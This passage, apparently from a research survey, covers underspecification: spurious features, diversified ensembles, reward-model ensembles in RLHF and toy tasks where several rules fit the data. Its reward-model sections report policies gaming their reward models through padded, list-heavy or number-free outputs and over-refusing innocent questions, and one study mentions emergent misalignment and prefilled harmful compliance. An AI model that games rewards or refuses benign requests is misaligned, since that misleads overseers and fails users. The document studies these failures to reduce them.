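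The best way to select conflicts also depends on the balance between the two kinds. In the celebrity photos, 49 out of 50 conflicts are of the same kind, so selecting equal numbers of each would be a mistake. For such datasets, the experimenters selected the strongest conflicts of either kind from a single pool. This did better than selecting each kind separately when the dataset was unbalanced, but worse when it was balanced.

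The other limitation is that the heads may learn to disagree over irrelevant features, as with the date stamps. Daniels and colleagues suggest penalizing differences in how the network represents the training data and the unlabelled data, but they did not test this with ACE.

ACE's total loss on held-out data, labelled and unlabelled together, tracked its test accuracy almost perfectly, so developers can use it to choose settings without any new labels. The loss on held-out training data alone was misleading for ACE and almost useless for DivDis when the correlation was complete. This conflicts with the DivDis inventors' suggestion that held-out accuracy can guide the choice of settings.

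Two of the six researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, also have a commercial interest in the method. They work at the company Aligned AI, which partly funded the study, and the paper describes a patent on the algorithm as pending.

### What varied environments add

All of these methods use labelled data from a single environment to produce candidate rules. Another approach is to collect labelled data from several environments, such as different countries or hospitals, and look for the features whose relation to the label stays the same. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows when this is possible in a simplified model with linear relations and normally distributed features.

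In their model, the label depends on some stable features plus noise. The spurious features depend on the label, with a strength that can vary between environments. Because the label includes the noise, the spurious features carry information about it that the stable features don't. The best predictor within any one environment therefore uses the spurious features, as the skin-cancer classifier used ink marks.

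If the strength is the same in every environment, comparing environments can't identify the stable features, even with unlimited data and any number of environments.

Once the strength varies, the amount of data needed depends on how much. Let d be the total number of features, k the number of stable ones, E the number of environments, and γ the size of the variation between environments. Under certain regularity conditions, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

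k(d − k) / (E γ²)

Doubling the variation reduces the requirement to a quarter, while doubling the number of environments only halves it. A few very different environments can therefore help more than many similar ones.

The variation also has to affect every spurious feature. If grass varies between countries but the time of day of the photos doesn't, the comparison shows only that grass is spurious. Zhou and colleagues' general condition requires at least d − k + 1 environments, where d is the number of features and k is the number of stable ones. For 20 features, 4 of them stable, that is 17 environments. Fewer can be enough if the spurious features vary in a simpler pattern.

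A simulation used four environments and 20 features, 4 of which were stable. When γ was 0.1, only 20% of the features the method selected were stable, the share expected from choosing at random. When γ was 0.6, all of them were stable. In a separate comparison, using ten times as much data raised the share of selected features that were stable from 70% to 100%.

Tests on images gave similar results. In one, a digit's colour predicted its label, and the experimenters varied how much this correlation differed between training environments. Invariant Risk Minimization, the method introduced with the cows and camels, had a worst-group accuracy of 61% when the correlation was the same in every environment and 84% when it differed greatly. Standard training also improved, from 54% to 76%. A similar comparison on bird photos is harder to interpret, because the "high diversity" condition removed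 the correlation between bird and background, which would help almost any method.

Sufficient variety doesn't guarantee that a practical algorithm will find the stable features. Zhou and colleagues constructed problems that an exhaustive search can solve with a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm can solve them if a certain search problem is as hard as they assume. An exhaustive search has to check 4,845 combinations to choose 4 features out of 20, and about 10^42 to choose 40 out of 200. Their result concerns the worst case, and they list several kinds of structure that make the search easy, such as spurious features whose correlation with the label visibly changes.

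Developers can check for such changes before using a special training method. They measure the correlation between the label and each feature an ordinary network has learned in every environment, then subtract each feature's lowest value from its highest. If the typical difference is small, Zhou and colleagues advise collecting data from more varied environments instead of more data from similar ones. For the classifier trained on cows in pasture, that would mean collecting labelled photos from places where cows also stand on sand.

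## Reward models that agree in training and disagree in use, from 2023

Most of the models so far learned categories such as "cow", and a person could quickly tell which label was right for a disputed photo. A reward model is trained on human judgements of quality. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a score that estimates how good people would find the response. Developers use the scores to train a language model or to choose among its outputs. If the human judgements fit more than one standard, a language model trained on the scores will learn to satisfy whichever standard the reward model happened to learn.

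### Fitting scores to comparisons

People find it easier to choose between two responses than to grade one, so the training data usually consists of pairs with the better response marked. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and fit it to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is

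p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Only the gap between two responses' scores matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, notes that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt and that the data leave the scores underdetermined for responses unlike those people compared. The arbitrary zero level is harmless, but the underdetermined scores are not. If people compared responses A and B to a prompt and chose A 73% of the time, but nobody compared either with C, the data would show how A scores relative to B but not how C scores relative to either.

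| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 4 |

All three models fit the data perfectly. Model 2 adds 10 to each of model 1's scores, which doesn't change any probability or ranking, so both rank A first. Model 3 ranks C first, and a language model trained with it would learn to write responses like C.

### Asking people where the models disagree

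At five minutes each, 100,000 human comparisons take more than four years of full-time work. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried to reduce this work by asking people only about pairs on which several reward models disagreed, much as Seung and colleagues had proposed for committees of student models.

Each model was a copy of the same pretrained language model, with 417 million parameters, that was given a new random final layer and fine-tuned on a random half of the data. The data recorded which of two summaries of a Reddit post people preferred. The selection procedure repeatedly drew 16 pairs of summaries at random and kept the pair on which the models' predictions varied most, until it had 4,096 pairs. Reward models trained on these pairs were no more accurate than models trained on 4,096 random ones.

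The selection rule might have been at fault, so Gleave and Irving also tested directly whether the ensemble's disagreement tracked its error. They replaced the human raters with a model trained on all the human data, so they knew the correct probability for every pair. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was 0.36 at best. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated and distinguished close comparisons from clear ones, but its members were often wrong on the same pairs.

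Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs little data because it stays close to what the model has already learned, but this also keeps the fine-tuned copies similar. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several models, but their own experiments used only one pretrained model at each size.

### Twenty-five reward models per task

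For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes. The group included D'Amour and Heller from the earlier underspecification study. Within each size, the pretraining runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size.

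Two of the tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit summaries and the other of an AI assistant's replies. In the table, accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons that a reward model predicted correctly, with the standard deviation across the 25 models. The last two columns show how often two reward models picked the same response from 16 that a language model had written.

| Task and model size | Held-out accuracy | Same pick, different pretraining seeds | Same pick, same pretraining seed |
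|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 44.7% | 69.5% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 39.4% | 65.1% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Replies, 220 million | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 40.6% | 62.0% |
| Replies, 770 million | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 41.3% | 57.9% |
| Replies, 3 billion | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 43.6% | 54.7% |

Reward models from different pretraining runs had nearly identical held-out accuracies but chose different responses more than half the time. Random picks would match about 6% of the time. Models from the same run agreed more often than models from different runs, which supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion. Larger models did not agree more than smaller ones, and among models from the same run, the larger ones agreed less.

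Agreement also fell as the number of candidates rose. For the largest summary models with different pretraining seeds, it was 78% with two candidates and 26% with 64.

Some of these differences are unimportant, because 64 summaries probably include several that are about equally good. The scores better show how much the models disagreed. An average summary scored 0.67. When one of the largest reward models selected the summary it scored highest out of 64, that score was 2.88 on average. Models from the same pretraining run gave the summary 2.63, and models from other runs gave it 2.35. About three quarters of the apparent improvement therefore also appeared in the scores from other runs, and the remaining quarter was specific to the model that selected the summary.

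Developers often also train the language model itself, called the policy, to produce high-scoring responses. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. To keep the policy close to the original model, the training objective subtracts λ times the KL divergence, a measure of the distance between the two. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt at intervals during this training and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less similar as training went on, especially when λ was low and the reward models had different pretraining seeds.

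Training the policy produces unfamiliar inputs, because the policy moves towards whatever its reward model scores highly. In the earlier experiments, these inputs came from outside the training process. Similarly, a developer who used the background rule to search for pictures of cows would tend to find the greenest fields, whether or not they contained a cow.

### What ensembles repaired

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should reduce how much the policy gains by exploiting any one mistake. The arbitrary zero level interferes with some ways of combining scores. If a developer takes the lower of the scores from models 1 and 2 in the first table, the result is always model 1's score, so model 2 has no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls every model towards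 the same zero level.

The next table compares ensembles of five reward models with single reward models. It shows how often the response each selected beat one from the original language model. The results are for the largest reward models, and each ensemble averaged its members' scores.

| Reward model | Summaries, best of 64 | Replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
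| Five with the same pretraining seed | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Eisenstein and colleagues used a still larger T5 reward model to compare the responses. It was trained on the same comparisons and could share the ensemble's errors, so they repeated the test using PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those comparisons, as the evaluator. The single models again did significantly worse than the ensembles. Different pretraining seeds gave a significant further gain on the summaries but not on the replies.

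Reinforcement learning was a harder test of the ensembles. With the smallest reward models on the summary task, reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 allowed the policy to optimize the reward much more strongly. The score from the large evaluator then fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model. With an ensemble of five reward models that had different pretraining seeds, it fell from −0.37 to −0.82, a drop about two thirds smaller.

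### Errors that the members shared

Eisenstein and colleagues also read what the trained policies wrote and found five habits that the ensembles had failed to prevent:

- Assistant replies turned into lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human data had this format, but the share rose to roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
- Reddit summaries became longer, doubling in length with the ensemble. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nowhere near that long.
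- The same summaries copied more from the original post. The longest stretch of shared text also doubled.
- News summaries became very short when the reward model scored factual accuracy.
- Those news summaries also left out numbers, presumably because a vague sentence is harder to contradict.

An ensemble's disagreement tends to be informative near the boundary between good and bad examples but too low far from the training data. The policy can move to responses unlike any that people compared, where all the reward models err in the same direction. Someone who checked only for disagreement would conclude that these responses were safe.

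A common safeguard is to score each response with several reward models and subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean score. Suppose that one of five reward models gives a bad response 4 and the others give it 1. The mean is 1.6 and the variance is 1.44, so subtracting half the variance leaves 0.88. If all five give it 4, the variance is zero and the score stays at 4. Taking the lowest of the five scores would also give 4.

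Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no calculation on the scores alone can detect an error that every reward model shares. If every model adds 2 points for length, the scores are the same as if long responses really were 2 points better. Finding the error takes outside information about quality or further assumptions. An error that adds the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt, like the constant of 10 in the first table, is harmless because the same response still scores highest.

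They also measure how much an ensemble loses when its members' errors are correlated. If J models have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. In one test, four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.56. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against the scores of another model. As they show, noise in that model's scores looks like an error shared by the whole ensemble. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the matching result for training. As an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the resulting policy converges to the one that is best according to the biased average.

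Using models from different developers does not remove the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the averaged judgements of four language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The policy's accuracy on school maths problems rose at first, then fell with longer training, while the ensemble's average judgement of the policy kept improving.

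A separate reward model can still expose an error that it does not share. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies trained to be harmless that refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while another harmlessness model gave them negative ones. The two models had generalized "harmless" to these questions in opposite ways, and anyone reading the refusals could see which model was wrong.

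### A more hopeful experiment

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reached a much more positive conclusion with less varied ensembles. Overoptimization occurs when a policy's score keeps rising after its true quality has started to fall. Each ensemble had five reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model with different seeds, which is the type of ensemble that did less well for Eisenstein and colleagues.

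Coste and colleagues scored each response using either the lowest score from several reward models or the mean of their scores minus a multiple of the variance. Neither method showed overoptimization when picking the best of up to 12,500 responses. The chosen responses were about 30% better than with single reward models, or 75% better when a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong. Plain averaging did lead to overoptimization with the wrong labels.

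In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced overoptimization but prevented it only with a small KL penalty, of weight 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which substantially reduced the policy's performance.

The source of the labels probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues had a larger "gold" reward model label the training pairs and also grade the final responses, so if it gave lists high scores, lists were good by definition. The wrong labels were random and didn't favour any particular kind of response, whereas human raters have habits. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project in which a summarizer learned to copy the opening sentences of articles, apparently because hurried raters took copying as a sign of accuracy. Every member of an ensemble trained on such ratings could learn to reward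 copying.

Eisenstein and colleagues also trained the policy roughly to convergence for each value of λ. Coste and colleagues recorded scores during training, when the policy could perhaps have earned more reward without moving further from the original model. The two papers' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. With different pretraining seeds, the large evaluator's score fell only for the smallest reward models. Only reading the text revealed the lists and missing numbers.

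### Love and freedom

The five T5 models differed only by seed, but commercial and open models also differ in architecture and training text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that these differences affect the values in reward models built on them. They studied ten leading reward models based on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word in a psychological word list as an answer.

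Reward models based on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those based on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference was 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered medium. In an earlier comparison of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest.

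Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the probabilities that the original language models gave these words before any preference training. They also trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. One-word answers are unlike the full responses that people normally compare, so the preference data may contain little information about how to score them. Here the pretrained model determines a value that the data leave open. An ensemble built only on Llama might never show that another answer was possible.

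### Many heads on one network

Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, so researchers more often put several output heads on one model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three heads on a shared network protected a policy against overoptimisation about as well as three separately fine-tuned reward models.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how much such heads differ when trained on identical data. They put ten heads on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained them on about 50,000 comparisons. They then used the heads to score responses from RewardBench, a benchmark with a better and a worse response to each prompt. The table gives the median variance in scores across the ten heads, with scores on a scale from 1 to 20.

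| Type of prompt | Score of the better response | Gap between the two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Difficult chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

On reasoning prompts, nearly all the variation was harmless because the heads gave different scores but almost the same gap between responses. On chat and safety prompts, the gaps themselves varied. Even then, the heads don't always disagree about which response is better, since two heads with gaps of 3 and 5 rank the same one higher. However, the heads may have missed much of the real ambiguity, because they shared a frozen network and could differ only in how they weighted its 2,048 outputs.

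Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, used this variance to keep the policy closer to the original model wherever the heads disagreed. This made results more consistent across 80 training runs per method, but it needs enough heads. In Banerjee and colleagues' simulations for the risk study, training left the policy worse than before in 3.4% of cases without a variance estimate, 2.3% with an estimate from five reward models, and 5.2% with an estimate from three.

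### Choosing heads with a user's labels

These methods treat disagreement as a warning. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) instead uses disagreement to adapt a reward model to a particular user. Yoonho Lee and Chelsea Finn, two of the inventors of DivDis, worked on the paper. The team trained 100 heads on a reward model with 2 billion parameters, adding only 550,000 parameters, or 0.03%.

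Each head adds the output of a small random network that never changes to the output of a small network that learns. Suppose the correct output for a training example is 1. If one head's fixed network gives 0.3, its trained network learns to give 0.7. If another's gives −0.5, its trained network learns to give 1.5, so both heads output 1. On unfamiliar inputs, the trained networks haven't learned to compensate for the fixed ones, so the heads give different answers.

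The method, called HyRe, then takes a few examples labelled by the user or drawn from the new task. If head k makes Lₖ errors on them, its weight is

wₖ = exp(−Lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ)

If 10 of the 100 heads make no errors on five examples and the other 90 make three each, reweighting raises the 10 accurate heads' share of the total weight from 10% to 69%. Reweighting needs no further training. It keeps the other heads in case the five examples were misleading, whereas DivDis keeps only the best head.

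Lee and colleagues trained the heads on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, and tested two versions of the base reward model on RewardBench. The label counts are per component dataset in the benchmark.

| Method | First base model | Second base model |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 84.5% | 88.4% |
| 100 heads with equal weights | 84.5% | 87.1% |
| HyRe with 1 label | 85.3% | 86.5% |
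| HyRe with 5 labels | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| HyRe with 10 labels | 87.2% | 89.7% |
| Best head, chosen with the test labels | 90.0% | 93.1% |

Simply averaging the heads gave no benefit. With ten labels, HyRe improved both models by one to three points. Some heads seem to have done even better (last row), but picking the best of 100 with the test labels inflates the score. On the difficult chat prompts, HyRe with ten labels still scored below the original reward model in both cases. In a separate test with five user personas, it improved accuracy by 20% on average over the best earlier model of this size.

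A test on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless replies shows the limits of reweighting. A reward model fine-tuned on the helpfulness comparisons predicted 73.0% of them correctly but only 32.6% of the harmlessness comparisons, well below chance. Fine-tuning on harmlessness gave almost exactly the reverse. The 100 heads, averaged equally, scored 66.3% on helpfulness and 50.9% on harmlessness. The best reweighting for harmlessness raised the harmlessness score to 57.7%, far below the 73.3% that fine-tuning reached. Apparently none of the heads, and no mixture that HyRe found, came close to matching the preferences in the harmlessness data.

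With more labels, fine-tuning would eventually outperform HyRe. On the Camelyon17 tumour images, HyRe was more accurate with 4 or 8 labels, but fine-tuning overtook it as the number grew. On four other datasets with distribution shift, reweighting the ensemble did not improve on the plain ensemble.

### Reward models made to differ

HyRe's heads differ because of their random parts, and nothing in the loss rewards disagreement. In early experiments, Lee and colleagues tried explicit penalties on similarity, like those in DivDis and the gradient method. They report that these penalties often overpowered the training signal and produced heads that were diverse but inaccurate. They give no figures for these experiments, so it is hard to judge how much the results would have improved with better settings.

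*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) added a diversity term to the loss for reward models. Its ensemble members share a pretrained model, and each adds a small set of trainable weights called a LoRA. Random starting weights alone did not make the members' disagreement useful. The diversity term rewards a large nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values and grows when its rows point in different directions. The norm is 1.41 for two members with weights (1, 0) and (1, 0), and 2 for two members with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). This makes the members' weights differ, but different weights can still produce the same scores, just as two models with different gradients can both identify cows by the grass around them.

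There are few results from 2026 on deliberately diversified reward models. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several reward models while a language model generates its response, and finds that the right weighting depends on how correlated the reward models are. It leaves how to make reward models diverse to future work.

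## Which rule a network learns when several fit, from 2024

Nobody can list all the rules that fit a collection of photos or human preferences, so it is hard to measure how often networks learn each one. Starting in 2024, researchers made this easier by designing artificial tasks with training data that fit at least two known rules. They trained hundreds or thousands of networks on these tasks and counted how many learned each rule.

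### Two tables that share their training entries

Suppose a network must learn to combine two numbers from 0 to 3. One rule adds them and subtracts 4 if the total is 4 or more. Another rule writes both numbers in binary and adds them digit by digit without carrying, so 1 and 1 make 0. The table gives the answer for each pair, or both answers where the rules differ.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
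| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 or 0 | 3 | 0 or 2 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 2 or 0 |

The rules agree on 12 of the 16 entries. If a network trains on only those 12, the data doesn't determine the other four.

Wu and Jaburi trained networks on larger tables of this kind. Each table describes a mathematical group, which is a set of elements with a way of combining any two that meets a few conditions, such as that every step can be undone. The 120 elements of one table were the possible rearrangements of five objects, combined by doing one after the other. Half of these rearrangements take an even number of swaps, and each of the others is an even one plus a fixed extra swap. The rival table treated the extra swap as a separate on/off switch that doesn't affect how the even rearrangements combine. The two tables agree on 7,920 of their 14,400 entries, or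 55%, and the networks trained on exactly those entries.

Small networks can complete an ordinary group table after training on a random 40% of it, though often only long after memorizing the training entries. When trained on the ambiguous entries, most networks completed neither table. Wu and Jaburi repeated the experiment on a much larger scale with the 24 rearrangements of four objects and the matching switch table.

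| Elements | Networks | Learned the rearrangement table | Learned the switch table | Learned neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100 | about 4% | about 6% | about 90% |
| 24 | 10,000 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 93% |

The gap between 4% and 6% is about two networks, so it could easily be chance. In the larger experiment, about 650 networks learned one table and about 50 learned the other, even though both tables fit the training entries perfectly.

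The networks that learned neither table could still generalize. When Wu and Jaburi trained networks on a random 60% of the shared entries, the networks always got the remaining shared entries right. Outside the shared entries, their answers varied widely and were generally not a mixture of the two tables. The near-optimal set therefore contained many rules besides the two that the experimenters had in mind, and training usually ended at one of these other rules. Checking only for the two known rules would not have identified what nine out of ten networks had learned.

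Further training on ambiguous data could also undo a rule a network had already learned. Wu and Jaburi trained networks on ordinary samples of the rearrangement table until they got every entry right, then continued training on the shared entries alone. About 7% of these networks partly lost the table, and 8% of networks first trained on the switch table partly lost that one. A few later recovered. All of them got every shared entry right throughout, so a test on those entries would not have detected any change.

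### Complexity as a predictor

If training favours simple rules, a measure of complexity should predict which table a network learns. Wu and Jaburi measured the remaining training loss, the overall size of the weights, and the local learning coefficient of each of the 10,000 trained networks. The local learning coefficient estimates how many weights effectively matter from how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly.

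All three were somewhat predictive. Networks that learned the more common rearrangement table tended to have low values. Those that learned the switch table tended to have a higher training loss and learning coefficient, though still lower than most networks that learned neither table. But many networks that learned neither also had low values, possibly because they had found another simple rule. The training loss and the learning coefficient were so closely correlated that the experiment couldn't show which of them mattered.

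Wu and Jaburi found no measure of the tables themselves that predicted which one a network would learn. In one pairing with 75% overlap, the networks learned only the table in which the order of the elements makes no difference, which seems simpler. In another pairing, order made no difference in either table, and no network learned either, possibly because the correct answers in that training set were unevenly distributed.

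### Counting parentheses or nesting them

In *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) built a similar ambiguity into a task where a network labels sequences of parentheses true or false. One rule checks only that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal. The other also requires proper nesting, with each closing parenthesis matched to an earlier opening one.

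| Sequence | Equal counts | Properly nested | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | yes | yes | training |
| `(()()` | no | no | training |
| `())(` | yes | no | test only |

The training data contained 200,000 different sequences, and both rules gave the same label to all of them. The experimenters trained 270 small transformers with one, two or three layers. For each combination of settings they used five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data, which makes 15 networks. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on fresh sequences of the training kind. The test then used 1,000 sequences on which the two rules disagree, as Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*

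| Layers | Networks | Followed the counting rule on every test sequence | Followed the nesting rule on at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

The other 176 networks followed neither rule so closely. Twelve of them, all with one layer, used an unplanned rule. They labelled a test sequence true if it began with an opening parenthesis and false otherwise. These networks made almost no errors in training, where this rule would have mislabelled half of the false sequences, so they must have used it only on unfamiliar sequences. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early in training. Many one-layer networks seemed to use it for a while, but it persisted only in those trained without weight decay, a common setting that keeps weights small.

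The effect of weight decay depended on the number of layers. It made the counting rule more common among networks with one or three layers and the nesting rule more common among those with two. Weight decay is supposed to favour simple solutions, so which rule counted as simpler varied with the architecture. This may be part of why Wu and Jaburi couldn't rank their tables by simplicity. LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, were all closer to the nesting rule.

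Chance also affected the results. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data often moved a network's score on the test sequences by ten percentage points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90. These networks are tiny, and Li and colleagues expect random variation to matter less at larger scale. The 100 BERT models described earlier show that it still occurs in a pretrained language model.

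### Predicting the rule from familiar inputs

DivDis and D-BAT can expose a disagreement only if the developer has unlabelled inputs on which the rules differ. Li and colleagues asked whether a network's internal activity on familiar inputs could reveal its rule instead.

The researchers looked at attention, the weights a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in a sequence. Each position has a depth, the number of opening parentheses so far minus the number of closing ones. In `())(`, the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0. A properly nested sequence never has a negative depth, so one might expect a network that applies the nesting rule to separate negative depths from the rest. They searched for attention heads (the units that compute these weights) that made this separation on at least 80% of the familiar sequences containing both negative and non-negative depths.

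Networks with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the test sequences. No one-layer network had such a head or learned to nest. Among deeper networks, having these heads helped predict the rule beyond what the training settings predicted. In every group of networks with identical settings that included both high and low nesting scores, the median score of networks without these heads was at or below the 25th percentile of those with them. This tendency is strong, but it isn't enough to tell which rule an individual network follows.

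The heads also did not always cause the behaviour that they predicted. Replacing all attention weights with equal ones lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only half a point on average, but often changed behaviour on the test sequences a lot. Networks with one type of head then followed the nesting rule less, while those with the more common type followed it more. The more common attention pattern had therefore hindered nesting, even though its presence was a good sign that a network had learned the rule.

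A developer could use such a sign without any unfamiliar inputs, which DivDis and D-BAT require. But they would need to know the rival rule well enough to guess what traces it leaves. For example, looking for attention patterns that track nesting would not have revealed the twelve networks that used only the first parenthesis.

### The same fine-tuning at different points in pretraining

Pretraining a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, but some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during a single run. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses checkpoints from two families of open models, OLMo3 and Apertus, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

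Most of the tests put an ambiguity into the prompt. In one, the model sees a list of sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer breaks the sequence. The model can do the arithmetic or continue the count. In another, how true each example statement sounds matches whether it is true. The claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, for example, sounds false and is false. The model then has to judge statements where the two don't match, such as the true statement that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year.

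The models switched back and forth between the two rules during pretraining. On the sums, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model was 81% correct after 2.17 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of training text, 0% correct after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% correct after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Larger models followed the intended rule more often but still switched between rules on harder tasks.

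A single further training step hardly affected a checkpoint's answers, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them, so the swings were not momentary noise. Wen and colleagues suggest that different circuits compete for limited capacity and that the text in each stretch of training helps determine which ones win. In a small experiment, they continued training one checkpoint on text selected either from stretches that had favoured arithmetic or from stretches that had favoured counting. Each selection steadied the model's behaviour in the expected direction.

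Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same set of programs with security holes. Fine-tuning on such code can make a language model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The code doesn't determine whether this happens, since a model could learn to write insecure code without otherwise changing. The researchers then asked each checkpoint broad questions, such as what to do about a husband the user is fed up with. They measured how much the fine-tuning had changed the probability of the misaligned answer choices, averaging over four random seeds.

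The same fine-tuning left some checkpoints measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the change flipped repeatedly during pretraining. The increases in misalignment are better supported. The slight decreases could be partly noise, and the study's main checks against noise concerned the prompting tests.

The practical differences between checkpoints were larger in another comparison. Wen and colleagues chose two OLMo3 checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on their prompting tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. They gave both the same general training, including 1,000 safety examples, and then tried to make them comply with harmful requests by supplying the opening words of a compliant answer. The earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of the time and the later one 21%. After identical training in mathematics, the earlier checkpoint also did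 better on a set of difficult science questions (36.3% against 29.8%). It also did better than the final pretrained model, but two selected checkpoints can't show how large such differences usually are.

Wen and colleagues tried to predict which checkpoints would generalize well, using five complexity measures based on the models' activations and gradients. When they picked the best layer for each measure, the average correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, but even a random measure reached 0.4 this way. As with the group tables, checkpoints that generalized well could be simple or complex by the same measure.

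### Do models converge on the same concepts?

These experiments suggest that ambiguous training often leads to different rules. An opposing view holds that the ambiguity shrinks as models grow, because they all come to represent the world in the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give three reasons to expect this:

- Fewer internal representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options.
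- Larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one.
- Simplicity bias, which they expect to be stronger in larger models, steers training towards the simplest of the solutions that remain.

If this is right, rules that depend on unnatural distinctions should become rare, and large models trained on broad data should extend a concept to new cases in much the same way as each other. A classifier trained on broad enough data would treat "cow" as a natural category, even if its labelled photos showed cows on grass.

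To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues found the items each model placed nearest to a given photo or caption, then measured how much these sets of neighbours overlapped between models. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Better language models were also more like image models, although the two kinds had trained on different data. But that overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference, and noted that systems built for one narrow task may use shortcuts and never converge.

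Other researchers dispute how much of the trend is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common similarity scores rise with model width even when two representations are unrelated. Studies also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and two models with 40 layers each have 1,600 pairs that could score highly by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the items to estimate the scores expected by chance. The upward trend in measures of overall structure then largely disappeared. Models' representations still increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

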